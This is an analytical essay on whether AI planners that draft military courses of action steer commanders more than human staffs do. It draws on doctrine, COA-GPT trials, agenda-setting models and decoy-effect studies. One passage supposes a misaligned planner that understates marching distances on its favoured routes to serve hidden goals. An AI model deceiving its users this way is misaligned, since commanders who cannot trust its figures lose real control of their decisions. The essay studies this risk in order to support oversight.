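# Do AI-drafted military options steer commanders more than a human staff's recommendation does?

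## How a staff offers options, and where AI now drafts them

A military commander is an officer with authority over a unit and responsibility for what it does. The commander's staff is a group of officers and soldiers who collect information, study the problem, write plans and turn decisions into orders. Armies have staffs because no one person can absorb everything a decision depends on, from the enemy's position to the fuel left in the trucks. Before a major operation, the staff normally gives the commander several courses of action and recommends one. A course of action is a broad plan for accomplishing a mission, detailed enough to compare with others.

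The option set consists of the courses of action presented together to the commander, their descriptions, and the comparison between them. Whoever writes the option set and the recommendation is the drafter. The drafter doesn't make the decision but can make some decisions more likely than others, because the commander works largely from what the drafter wrote. Human staffs have always had this influence. The US military is now trying out AI systems as drafters, and it is an open question whether their options influence a commander more than, less than, or as much as a human staff's.

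### From mission to order

The US Army plans in seven steps, which it calls the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, restates the steps from the field manual of the time. In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, to seize a town on the far bank of a river by dawn.

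The process begins with receipt of mission. The brigade staff gathers its maps and the division's order and works out how much time it has. The commander gives initial guidance, including how far to shorten the process, and the headquarters sends its battalions a warning order so they can start preparing.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff identifies the stated and implied tasks and the limits in the division's order, and studies the enemy and the ground. The commander does his own analysis alongside so that he can judge the staff's work against it. He then issues his intent, a short account of what success looks like, and his planning guidance, which should name courses of action he wants the staff to examine and rule out any he will not accept. The staff also sets its evaluation criteria at this point, such as simplicity, time required or casualties, before any options exist, to remove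 one source of bias from the later comparison.

In the third step, course-of-action development, the staff compares the two sides' strength, brainstorms options, and writes a statement and draws a sketch for each. It briefs these to the commander, who can drop or change some before the staff analyzes them. During course-of-action analysis, the staff war-games each option against what the enemy might do and notes where it fails. In course-of-action comparison, the staff weighs the options against the criteria, commonly in a decision matrix, a table of options and weighted scores. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes it up as an operations order for the battalions to carry out.

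An option must pass five tests to be valid. The Marine Corps uses the same five, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* summarizes each in one line. The failures in the right-hand column come from the river case.

| Test | What it requires | An option that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The unit can do it with the time, space and resources it has | A crossing that needs bridging equipment the brigade lacks |
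| Acceptable | The gain justifies the cost and risk | An assault that takes the town but leaves too few soldiers to hold it |
| Suitable | It accomplishes the mission within the commander's intent and guidance | Shelling the town from the near bank |
| Distinguishable | It differs significantly from the other options, for instance in manoeuvre, phasing or use of reserves | The same bridge crossing half an hour later |
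| Complete | It covers the main effort, the actions that support it and the supplies that sustain it, with tasks for each | A crossing with no plan for getting fuel to the far bank |

None of the five criteria requires the set to cover the plausible range. A staff that offers two quite different bridge crossings but never thinks of the shallow ford to the south has produced a valid set. The Center warns staffs against writing one good course of action among several "throwaway" ones, but this advice concerns effort and honesty, and a staff can follow it and still miss the ford.

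The staff presents its options to the commander at the decision briefing. It first covers the higher commanders' intent, the state of the brigade and the latest intelligence, then goes through each option's assumptions, war-game results, advantages and risks. It ends by recommending one option. If the staff cannot agree, the executive officer, who runs the staff, decides which option to recommend. The staff should also tell the commander about any significant disagreement.

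The commander can accept the recommendation or choose another option. He can also alter an option or propose his own plan, but the staff then has to war-game the new version and report the results. If he rejects all the options, the staff starts course-of-action development again. The redraft cost is the time and effort each of these refusals takes, and some friction with people who have worked through the night.

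### Authority and influence

All the authority in this process belongs to the commander. He can overrule a unanimous staff without giving a reason, and if the attack fails he is the one who answers for it. The drafter has influence of another kind, over what the commander has in front of him when he chooses. It runs through four channels:

1. Which options exist. If nobody writes up the ford, the commander can choose it only by thinking of it himself.
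2. How each option is described. "A fast crossing under fire" and "a crossing that surprises the enemy" may be the same crossing.
3. How the options are compared. Say the bridge scores 3 for speed and 1 for protecting the force, the ford scores 1 and 3, and high scores are good. Double the weight on speed and the bridge wins by 7 to 5. Double the weight on protection and the ford wins by the same margin.
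4. Which option the drafter recommends.

A commander who uses the process as the Army intends has some defence against being steered through each channel. He has done his own analysis, given guidance on what to examine, adjusted the criteria and their weights, and seen the options once before the war game. A tired commander with four hours to plan may have done very little of this.

To compare drafters it helps to have a quantity. Steering power is how much likelier the commander is to choose the drafter's favourite than he would be from a neutral set with no recommendation:

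steering power = P(favourite chosen, given the drafter's set and recommendation) − P(same option chosen, given a neutral set and no recommendation)

Suppose the staff favours the ford. Of 100 commanders who read the staff's set of options, 60 choose the ford. Of 100 similar commanders who read a neutral set, 35 do. The steering power is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

The subtraction matters because commanders may accept a recommendation they would have chosen anyway. If 55 of the second hundred had chosen the ford, the same 60 acceptances in the first would amount to a steering power of only 5 points. The staff and the commanders would mostly have agreed already, as expected when a staff knows its commander. Steering power also doesn't measure harm, since a staff doing its job steers its commander when it argues him out of a bad plan.

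The neutral set is an idealisation, since nobody drafts without views. An experimenter can get fairly close by giving half of a group of officers the options in random order, in matched wording and with no recommendation. But that design can't detect omissions, because if the drafter left out the ford, neither half of the group sees it. Somebody else has to write the neutral set from the same mission and intelligence to catch what the drafter omitted.

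Cumulative steering is the combined effect of steering over many decisions and many headquarters. If ten headquarters each make 40 decisions a year, and steering power is 25 points throughout, the drafters change about 100 of the 400 decisions. If five staffs lean toward bold plans and five toward cautious ones, about 50 decisions move each way, and the force as a whole becomes no bolder. If all ten lean toward bold plans, all 100 decisions move in the same direction. A consistent lean is a tilt, whether or not anyone intends it. Cumulative steering could therefore rise even if steering power in each decision stayed level or fell.

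### The AI planners now in trial

An AI planner is a system that drafts courses of action and may recommend one. Most recent planners use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Their main attraction is speed. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* cites an Air Force trial in which software wrote its options in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes, though the vendor had cleaned the data beforehand.

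An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from those its developers and users intend. A misaligned planner might understate the marching distance on the routes it favours to serve such a goal. A planner that is only unreliable could give the same wrong distance by mistake, so the commander could not tell the two faults apart from the number alone.

The US Army's own AI planner is COA-GPT, a project of the Army Research Laboratory. The original version, described in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, long since overtaken by newer models. It had a standing instruction to act as a commander's assistant, along with extracts from doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. The user adds the mission, the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units. Within seconds the system returns several options, each with a name, a purpose and a map. The user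 picks one, types corrections and gets back a revised plan. Once the user approves the plan, the system simulates it and reports the losses and a score.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A task force had to cross a river using some of its four bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. A plan earned ten points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and every enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for every friendly unit destroyed or sent back across. They report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than a human expert or the reinforcement-learning programs they compared it with, which learn by trial and error.

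However, the experiment has almost no bearing on whether AI-drafted options steer commanders, because no commander was weighing the options freely. Goecks and Waytowich standardised the human feedback to keep the comparison fair. Every plan that received corrections received the same two, one of which told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation units.

By July 2026 COA-GPT had reached Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. In its release on DVIDS, the military's media service, the Army describes the system as an experimental testbed that leaders can direct by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says it lets them generate and compare options, so the software now supports comparison as well as drafting. Its modular design lets researchers swap components without rebuilding the whole system,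 so any influence on commanders measured in one version may not hold in the next. The Army gives no figures on how often leaders took the software's options, but its questions for future work include how generative AI shifts the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs.

The Pentagon's Agent Network is closer to operations. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department) launched it in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Much of this concerns targeting, and an option to strike a target is narrower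 than a course of action. But MeriTalk reports that officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action, and that the first uses will include military decision-making and what officials call predictive targeting.

The Department of War also says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That may well be true, but software can still influence the decisions commanders make. If it finds the options and words their presentation, it already works through two of the four channels, and if it also recommends a course of action, it works through a third.

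Oversight of the agents looks less settled. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme says tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and thinks governing them all will be nearly impossible. The number of agents already deployed gives this concern some support. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that its general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, had deployed over 60,000. Most of those are probably unrelated to courses of action (Stanley's examples are looking up the US Code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict), but he also mentioned a joint project with European Command that applies agents to decision-making in a combatant command.

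In the autumn, the Army announced contracts worth $93.6 million with nine companies to field applications in its Next Generation Command and Control software, Ceder (2026) reported on 14 October in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. Onebrief, which sells an AI-based planning platform, says that it won one of the contracts and that the software will go to I Corps after a year of prototyping with the 4th Infantry Division. The applications cover everything from fires to supply, so the total does not show how much the Army is spending on AI-drafted options.

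Vendors' claims about speed warrant scepticism. Onebrief's chief executive describes planning work that fell from hours to minutes. Scale AI's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises that time saving alongside results from Thunderforge, a planning project at the Pacific and European commands. Independent evidence is scarce in the United States and elsewhere. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design study by South Korean defence researchers, attributes the shortage of public detail and evaluation to secrecy and commercial restrictions.

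Some headquarters have kept people more involved in the drafting. When US Space Command tried AI in campaign planning in November 2025, staff members checked the software's output, an arrangement one of its analysts called "AI generated, human curated". *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the teams switched to a different AI tool on the second day so they could compare what each tool produced.

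### The brigade that kept AI out of the options

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went further and did not use AI on the options at all, though it used AI heavily in the rest of its planning. Three captains on its staff describe that work, done during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Another drafted the mission analysis. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer spent twenty minutes at a map talking through a defensive operation. Half an hour later, the software had written a first draft of the operations order from the transcript. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in roughly 23 hours.

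The plans officer did not use the software to develop courses of action. He worked out the concepts by hand with the commander and the operations officer. The captains give two reasons. First, developing options takes tactical imagination, a feel for terrain and for the enemy, and a sense of how much risk this particular commander will accept. Second, Army doctrine makes planning "commander driven and staff supported", and they think the choices of what is decisive, where to mass forces and what to do with the reserve belong to the commander. They base this limit on the nature of command rather than on a regulatory ban, because they believe command responsibility is not an administrative task and an officer cannot hand it to a machine.

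This is testimony from people who took part. The brigade never had software write a set of options to compare with its own, so the rotation can't show that an AI planner would have done worse. Software also influenced the planning a little more than the captains suggest. When software lists the constraints in the division's order, its list affects which plans later look suitable. The executive officer also had an AI tool generate hard questions about the plan, and put them to the staff. People checked and interpreted this material, but it had already shaped what they were thinking about.

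The captains did record errors in polished, well-formatted text that gave no sign of being wrong, a problem they call "hidden confidence." The software misnamed units and inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance. It invented plausible names for control measures that were not in the original order. It also got time-and-distance calculations wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains don't say how often these errors occurred.

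Mistakes like these in an order can send a company to the wrong place, but the damage can be harder to see when they occur in a set of options. If a mistake adds an hour to the estimated march to the ford, the brigade no longer appears able to reach the town by dawn. The staff drops the ford because it fails the feasibility test, and the commander never learns that it was possible. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the software has no bias toward a particular route.

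At Fort Polk, the section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains credit the chiefs' refusal to treat AI output as validated. The chiefs could also check the draft against the division order and a plan their own headquarters had just made. A staff that gets its plan from the software still has the division order, but it has no plan of its own to compare with the draft.

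## How much a human staff steers by writing the options

An Army staff should give its commander several workable courses of action (COAs), but it often develops only one seriously. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who taught the planning process, describes staffs as "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)". A directed COA is one the commander has already told the staff to prepare. The throwaways bring the total to the three the process calls for, and nobody expects the commander to choose them.

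The commander, rather than the staff, may be doing the steering here. If he asked for the bridge crossing, he will take it whatever the alternatives are, so the staff has almost no power to steer him. But he loses a serious test of his own idea. Brender adds that a throwaway can't be reused as a branch plan or a deception plan, while a rejected course that could have worked can. The unit keeps a branch plan ready in case circumstances change, and the enemy may well believe a deception plan that the unit could have carried out.

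If the favourite is the staff's own, the same three slides can mislead the commander. He sees one plan that his officers worked on all day and two that they wrote in an hour, and he may mistake the difference in polish for a difference in merit. Brender doesn't count how often either case occurs. His remark is based on one instructor's experience, though the Army's own warning against throwaway options is consistent with it.

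A drafter can also put his preferred option between two extremes, a technique known in Washington as the "Option C" gimmick. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (The National Interest, 2013) gives examples from two wars, including Vietnam policy papers that set a middle option between humiliating defeat and total war. That middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment. Each increase looked reasonable beside the two extremes, and together they made an enormous commitment that nobody had to choose as a whole.

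Putting the preferred option in the middle works less well on people who have seen it done before, because they can correct for it. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, used this tactic to present his review of Afghanistan policy in early 2009, and according to the journalist Bob Woodward, everyone in the room recognised it.

Inflated requests are harder to correct for. A former White House official described the incentive to the writer Rosa Brooks, whom The National Interest quotes. If planners believe a mission needs 50,000 troops and expect the White House to halve every request, they will ask for 100,000. When both sides guess right, the mission gets its 50,000 and the inflation hasn't affected the decision. But the president can no longer tell from the request how many troops the planners think they need, and a general who honestly asks for 50,000 gets 25,000. The magazine is unsure whether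 Brooks is right about this cycle, which outsiders can't easily check.

Large troop requests can also have a less cynical explanation. *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, a 2016 Council on Foreign Relations paper by Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, traces them to officers' professional training. Officers learn to err on the side of overstating a threat, and they expect each soldier to face less danger in a larger force. Civilians often assume that fewer troops mean fewer casualties. A suspicious White House can therefore mistake ordinary military caution for a bargaining tactic.

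### The 2009 Afghanistan options

Barack Obama suspected the military of steering him through the options it wrote when he was deciding on troops for Afghanistan in the autumn of 2009. Davidson and colleagues write that it gave him three options: 20,000 more troops for a "hybrid" counterterrorism mission, 40,000 for a counterinsurgency campaign, and 85,000 for a more robust one. The largest was politically impossible, and the uniformed leadership immediately backed 40,000. Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General David Petraeus, who ran the US command for the region, designed a war game to test 40,000 against 20,000. Other military advisers urged the president's National Security Council to boycott it because they thought the result was already decided. Obama told the chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options."

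The politics of the 85,000 figure support his view, and so does how quickly the leadership settled on the middle option. But Davidson and colleagues also describe how planners can produce such a set of options without scheming. Planning a deployment in full means working out which units move, in what order, and what supplies they need. Planners short of time often do this only for one preferred course, then add a "high" and a "low" variant in less detail. The president then gets one real option and two thin ones, which steer him as much as if the staff had set out to manipulate him.

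The sources also disagree about the low option. The National Interest puts it at 10,000 to 11,000 troops, mostly to train Afghan forces, while the other account puts it at 20,000. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same review. An option of 10,000 for training looks like an extreme included to make 40,000 seem moderate, whereas 20,000 was a serious alternative that Mullen and Petraeus thought worth testing.

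Robert Gates, the defence secretary, then worked out a compromise of 30,000 troops, plus 4,500 support troops and 10 percent flexibility. Obama estimated that this would push the real total above 36,000, and complained that the military was "really cooking the thing in the direction they wanted". He authorised 30,000. The drafters didn't get the option they preferred, but Obama may have ended up closer to it than he would have with a neutral set of options. One decision can't show whether he did, because nobody knows what he would have chosen from a different set.

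### What a drafter gains from a monopoly on options

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents a simple economic model of the power that comes from writing the options. It deals with public votes on spending, such as school budgets. An official called the agenda setter makes one proposal, which voters can accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law fixes in advance, perhaps last year's budget or nothing. They can't hold out for the amount they would like best, because nobody else can propose it.

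The setter can extract more when the fallback is worse. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement for a terrible bridge than for a decent one, so a department that wants to spend as much as possible will propose a more expensive bridge when the old one is terrible. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge, if one is worth building, doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

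A staff that writes the options can act as an agenda setter. Suppose force levels run from 0 to 100, where 0 means doing nothing. The commander's ideal is 40 and the staff's is 70. The commander judges each option by its distance from 40. The staff offers him 5, 70 and 100, which are 35, 30 and 60 points from his ideal, while doing nothing is 40 points from it. He picks 70, the staff's ideal, because it is the nearest. He would have picked 40 if the staff had offered it.

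The 5 and the 100 don't affect this result, because the commander would still have preferred 70 to doing nothing if the staff had offered it alone. The staff's power comes entirely from leaving out everything near 40. Adding an option meant to be rejected can even backfire. If the staff had offered 15 instead of 5, that option would have been only 25 points from the commander's ideal, and he would have chosen it.

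A staff that would rather do nothing can use the same method. It offers only 100, which is further from the commander's ideal than 0, so he does nothing. Estimates in 1992 that intervening in Bosnia would take 400,000 troops had roughly this effect on Bill Clinton's administration, which Davidson and colleagues describe as paralysed by them, though the planners may well have believed the figure.

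Romer and Rosenthal deal with a single vote, but a commander can send his staff back to work. Suppose he can order a redraft that yields 40, at a redraft cost of 20 points on the same scale. An option of 70 now loses, because it leaves him 30 points from his ideal and the redraft costs only 20. He will accept anything up to 60, so 60 is the most the staff can get. (Assume that he accepts when the two come out equal.) In general:

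highest level he accepts = his ideal + the smaller of (redraft cost, distance from his ideal to doing nothing)

The staff gets that level or its own ideal, whichever is lower.

| Redraft cost | Highest level the commander accepts | What the staff gets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 70 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the redraft cost is above 30, the staff gets everything it wants. Below 30, the staff loses one point for every point the cost falls, so it matters whether software lowers it.

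This assumes that the commander knows 40 is feasible. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a probability p that it is. If 40 is feasible, asking for a redraft loses him 20 points. If it isn't, he ends up with 70 anyway and loses 50 points in total. His expected loss is 20p + 50(1 − p), which is less than the 30 points he loses by accepting 70 only if p is above two-thirds. A commander who is only half sure that a better plan exists will therefore accept the staff's. If a redraft lost him 10 points instead of 20, he would need to be only a third sure. Omitting an option therefore helps the staff in two ways, because it removes both the option and the commander's main reason to think it exists.

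The model leaves out the best reason to listen to a staff, which is that the staff may know something the commander doesn't. Romer and Rosenthal assume certainty, where voters know what they want and the setter knows it too. But if the staff wants 70 because its scouts have found a second enemy battalion, a sensible commander should move toward 70 once he hears about it. To an observer, this looks the same as being outmanoeuvred, because in both cases the commander wanted 40 and chose 70.

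### Decoys and compromises in the laboratory

In the model, throwaway options don't affect the commander's choice, because how much he likes 70 doesn't depend on the other options he sees. But psychologists have found that people's preferences can depend on the alternatives they're shown.

In the attraction effect, also called the decoy effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but worse one is added. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered about 500 people a choice between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516. Some people also saw a decoy, a 23 percent chance of $507, which has both lower odds and a smaller prize than the $516 gamble. Almost nobody took the decoy, but adding it doubled the share choosing the $516 gamble, from 14 to 28 percent.

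The compromise effect, which an "Option C" drafter hopes for, is the tendency to favour an option because it lies between two others. In 1989 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson tied both this effect and the attraction effect to people's search for a choice they can give reasons for. He found that the attraction effect was stronger among people who expected to have to justify their choice to others, as commanders do. A commander can easily tell a superior that the chosen option beat another on every criterion, or that it was the balanced one.

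A staff that follows doctrine will find a decoy harder to use than a pair of extremes, because a good decoy has to resemble the option the staff favours. If that option is a bridge crossing, offering the same crossing with less artillery would make it look better, but the weaker version should fail the Army's test that options differ significantly from one another. A reckless assault and a timid feint on either side of the favourite would pass that test easily, though the staff would still have to argue that both were acceptable.

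The evidence for decoys also weakened once researchers moved away from tables of numbers. When Frederick and colleagues showed the chances of winning as a shaded area on a wheel instead of a percentage, the decoy made no real difference, with 24 percent choosing the $516 gamble without it and 26 percent with it. Across 38 studies, they found the effect in four of the five cases where people saw only numbers, and in two of the five where something like a picture or description accompanied the numbers. It never appeared in another 27, where people chose among things like drinks, hotel rooms, jelly beans and fruit, and could taste, touch or see at least one of the qualities they were judging. In one case the decoy backfired, and the share choosing Volvic spring water fell from 70 to 52 percent when the researchers added another spring water, called Duck Fart. A staff that puts a weak bridge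 plan next to its good one might likewise make the commander less likely to choose a bridge plan.

The most recent large test gives the effect more support. For *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) published their design and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They recruited 2,293 people online, most of whom chose among three versions of products such as highlighters, laptops and flats. The study varied the format (tables or bar charts), the layout and the order of the options, and the attraction effect appeared in 23 of the 24 combinations. Leaving aside people who chose the decoy itself, about 60 percent took the option it was meant to help. Without any effect, the figure would have been 50 percent, because the decoy favoured each product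 equally often, so the decoy added about 10 percentage points.

A briefing slide contains both kinds of material. Its decision matrix is a table of numbers, a format in which decoys work, but it usually scores every criterion on the same scale, and Hasan and colleagues found weaker effects for products described that way. For flats, laptops and cars with both qualities rated out of ten, 11 of the 24 combinations reached significance and the share was nearer 58 percent. (Splitting the data also left fewer choices in each test, which accounts for some of the drop.) The sketch of the manoeuvre and the paragraph describing it are more like the materials in the studies where decoys failed. In one comparison, Frederick and colleagues reproduced an earlier decoy result using verbal descriptions with numerical ratings, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ratings.

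A throwaway option therefore probably has most of its effect in the comparison table, and less while the operations officer is talking the commander through the map. The order of the slides may matter as well. Hasan and colleagues found the strongest effect when people saw the decoy first, then the favourite, then its rival, and the weakest when the rival came between the other two. A staff decides the order of its own briefing, usually without thinking about decoys.

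The US Naval Research Laboratory has tested these effects on problems closer to military work. One question in *Elicitation of Cognitive Biases in Military Decision-Making Contexts*, by Livingston, Decker and colleagues, had people choose a computer network for their group. One design was slow and secure, another was faster but less secure, and the third was a decoy, slightly slower and slightly less secure than the fast one. Across the attraction questions, people made the choice the decoy should encourage between 61 and 74 percent of the time, depending on how they felt about graphs. Adding graphs to the questions made no difference.

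Those percentages don't show how much the set of options steered people's choices. Livingston and colleagues report no group that chose between just the two main options, so perhaps two-thirds of people simply like fast networks. They also summarize their results more modestly, writing that many choices were consistent with the biases "but not a majority", though that may be because the summary covers all three biases they tested. For the compromise effect, people said on about a third of trials that they were looking for a balance or for something in the middle.

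The third was zero-risk bias, a preference for removing one danger completely even when another choice would do more good overall. In the scenario, a storm is about to hit two bases that have too few covers for their tanks. Of the three plans, two would each lose about ten tanks in total, and one would lose twelve at one base but none at the other. People who gave quick wrong answers on a short reasoning test were more likely to choose the plan that lost twelve. A drafter who wanted that plan chosen could lead with the base where every tank survives, without misstating any number on the slide.

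None of these experiments gave commanders a set of options written by a real staff. Neither Brender nor Davidson and colleagues count how often commanders take the option their staff recommends, and that count alone wouldn't show how much the staff steers them. The case that human staffs steer commanders rests on the model and on episodes like Afghanistan. The only usable number, an effect of about 10 points for a decoy, comes from people who were paid 50 cents to make hypothetical shopping choices for about seven minutes.

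### How commanders and presidents push back

A commander can most easily guard against this steering before the staff drafts any options. In the model, the staff got its power by leaving out a force of 40, and a commander can prevent that by telling his staff at the outset to examine a force of that size. Even if 40 turns out not to be feasible, the staff will tell him why.

Early guidance can also go too far. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, put civilian deputies inside the planning staff and bargained with its commander over troop numbers. Davidson and colleagues report that the plan went from 385,000 troops to 145,000, with 130,000 in reserve. The staff clearly had not steered Rumsfeld. But when General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, said that stabilising Iraq would take far more troops, Rumsfeld publicly rejected the estimate and the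 other chiefs sidelined Shinseki. Davidson and colleagues judge that the force was too small for what followed. A superior who fixes the answer in advance escapes his staff's influence but also loses its corrections. The same happens on a smaller scale when Brender's commander directs one course of action and gets two throwaway alternatives.

A commander can also reject the whole set of options. Obama did so in early 2009, months before the quarrel over three options. His commanders asked for 30,000 more troops, a figure from a study begun under George W. Bush. The White House turned the request down, and a new review found an immediate need for only 13,000. The National Security Council's staff asked for the numbers again, which angered Mullen, and another estimate gave 17,000. Obama approved 17,000 and, after further study, 4,000 more. The redrafts got him a smaller deployment, but according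 to Davidson and colleagues, the argument over troop numbers crowded out discussion of strategy and left suspicion that lasted into the autumn.

A second opinion made rejection possible. Several senior officers on the National Security Council doubted the calculations behind the 30,000, and the White House felt justified in refusing once it had heard them. In the model's terms, they raised the president's estimate of the chance that a smaller number would work. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would give voters what they wanted or let the setter keep some of his power.

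Presidents have other ways of managing a military that disagrees with them. Payne (2023), in *Bargaining with the Military*, identifies four in the conduct of Bush and Obama during the Iraq War, drawing on dozens of interviews with officials and commanders:

- deferring, which means accepting what the generals want
- horse-trading over troop deployments
- side-stepping, or turning to other advisers who are closer to the president's view
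- stacking the deck, so that the military recommends what the president already wanted

Only horse-trading and side-stepping clearly reduce a drafter's influence. A president who defers accepts that influence, and one who stacks the deck gets a recommendation he was already going to accept.

Payne argues that presidents bargain with the military because overruling it is politically damaging. Polls during the Iraq War found that an average of 76 percent of Americans had high confidence in the military, against 40 percent for the presidency. If a disagreement leaks, the public is more inclined to believe the generals. This political risk can strongly discourage a president from asking for new options, even when a staff could write them in a day. A brigade commander doesn't face that risk, but redrafting takes hours he needs before an attack, and he has no National Security Council to check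 the arithmetic.

Sometimes the staff won't write options at all. James Steinberg, Clinton's deputy national security adviser, recalled that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs "simply did not want to provide options" against al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. The administration gave most of the counterterrorism work to the CIA instead.

Persistent pressure can produce a broader set of options, though slowly. In 2013, two years into planning for the war in Syria and with Congress calling for "real" options, General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set out five in a public letter, each with its own goal, costs and risks. Davidson and colleagues call the letter the short, clear document that many civilians had been waiting for. Syria had been breaking up during those two years, and many of the options planners had prepared earlier no longer suited conditions there.

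## Three answers: the power is inherited, amplified or weakened

A human staff has the most power to steer its commander when redrafting the options takes a lot of effort and nobody else can check the staff's work. An AI planner that wrote the options instead would inherit that power if those conditions stayed the same, amplify it if they shifted in the drafter's favour, and weaken it if they shifted in the commander's favour.

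Few people argue for any of these answers in full. Most officers and researchers who write about AI in headquarters are debating how to use it, and they commit to one or two of the premises along the way. Each full argument here is therefore partly a reconstruction, and the argument that the power is inherited is almost entirely one.

### The inherited answer

1. Whoever writes the option set decides which options exist, describes them, compares them and recommends one.
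2. A commander can resist only with what he already knows, the time he has to think, and the redraft cost he is willing to pay.
3. Putting an AI planner in the staff's place changes none of these.
4. So the planner steers the commander about as much as the staff did, though perhaps toward different options.

Political scientists have long accepted something like the first premise. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He was writing about political opponents, who can rarely agree on what the issues are because whoever defines them has already gained an advantage. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model also supports the premise, because the most a commander will accept doesn't depend on who wrote the proposal.

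Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, doubts that a staff officer's explanation of his recommendation is worth as much as it seems. Her doubt weakens the objection that a commander can ask the officer why he recommended the ford, while nobody can see inside a language model. Kovite, a lawyer and Army reservist, cites research on how poorly people know their own reasons, including an experiment in which many people explained why they preferred a photograph they had not chosen. The officer may sincerely say he recommended the ford for surprise when his real reason was that his last bridge crossing went badly. If so, commanders have always relied on drafters whose reasoning they couldn't see.

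Nobody appears to have defended the whole argument for AI planners. Its third premise is the weak one, and people who hold either of the other two answers reject it. Some think that a commander reads a machine's work differently from a staff's, or that a machine doesn't have some of the limits a staff has. Others think that software makes it easy to redraft the options.

### The amplified answer

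1. Four frictions limit a human drafter. Officers argue over the draft, and a section that loses the argument can record a formal disagreement, called a non-concurrence. Staffs in different headquarters lean in different directions. A convincing straw-man option, or throwaway, takes hours to write. And the officers who recommend a plan may have to answer for it.
2. An AI planner can write a whole set with nobody arguing, carry one tilt into every headquarters that uses it, and turn out straw-man options in seconds. It has no career to lose.
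3. Commanders give its work at least as much authority as a staff's.
4. Each time they defer to it, they get less practice in judging for themselves.
5. So steering power rises in each decision, and cumulative steering rises faster, because the tilts of different headquarters no longer cancel out.

The amplified answer has the most supporters, though some of their best-known claims would fit the inherited answer equally well. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only recommends. They blame the lack of scrutiny on a presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact, which they reject because these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". But a human staff also does this whenever it leaves a possible course of action, such as crossing a river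 at a ford, out of the options it presents.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the same kind of omission in targeting. A commander with automation bias sees several targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets, so more scepticism about the recommendation wouldn't help. Talbert, an Army reservist and data scientist, wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing options or indicate uncertainty. He concedes that the failure "is not new" but says AI accelerates it. To support the amplified answer, one would also have to show that AI removes something that used to restrain a staff.

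Personal responsibility may be one difference between a human staff and software. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally, because their commander will act on their advice and soldiers' lives depend on it. An officer who feels this responsibility has a reason to point out the weakness in the plan he favours. Software may list the same weakness, but it would do so because of its training or instructions.

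The variety among staffs is another. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that language models that write courses of action will probably exert "an ideological influence" on how militaries think and fight. The paper presents this as a reason for more research and doesn't claim to have measured it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, sees some of this uniformity as an advantage, because when COA-GPT works from extracts of doctrine, the quality of its plans depends less on which officers are on shift. Both could be right, since an AI planner can raise the standard of every headquarters' plans and also push them all in the same direction.

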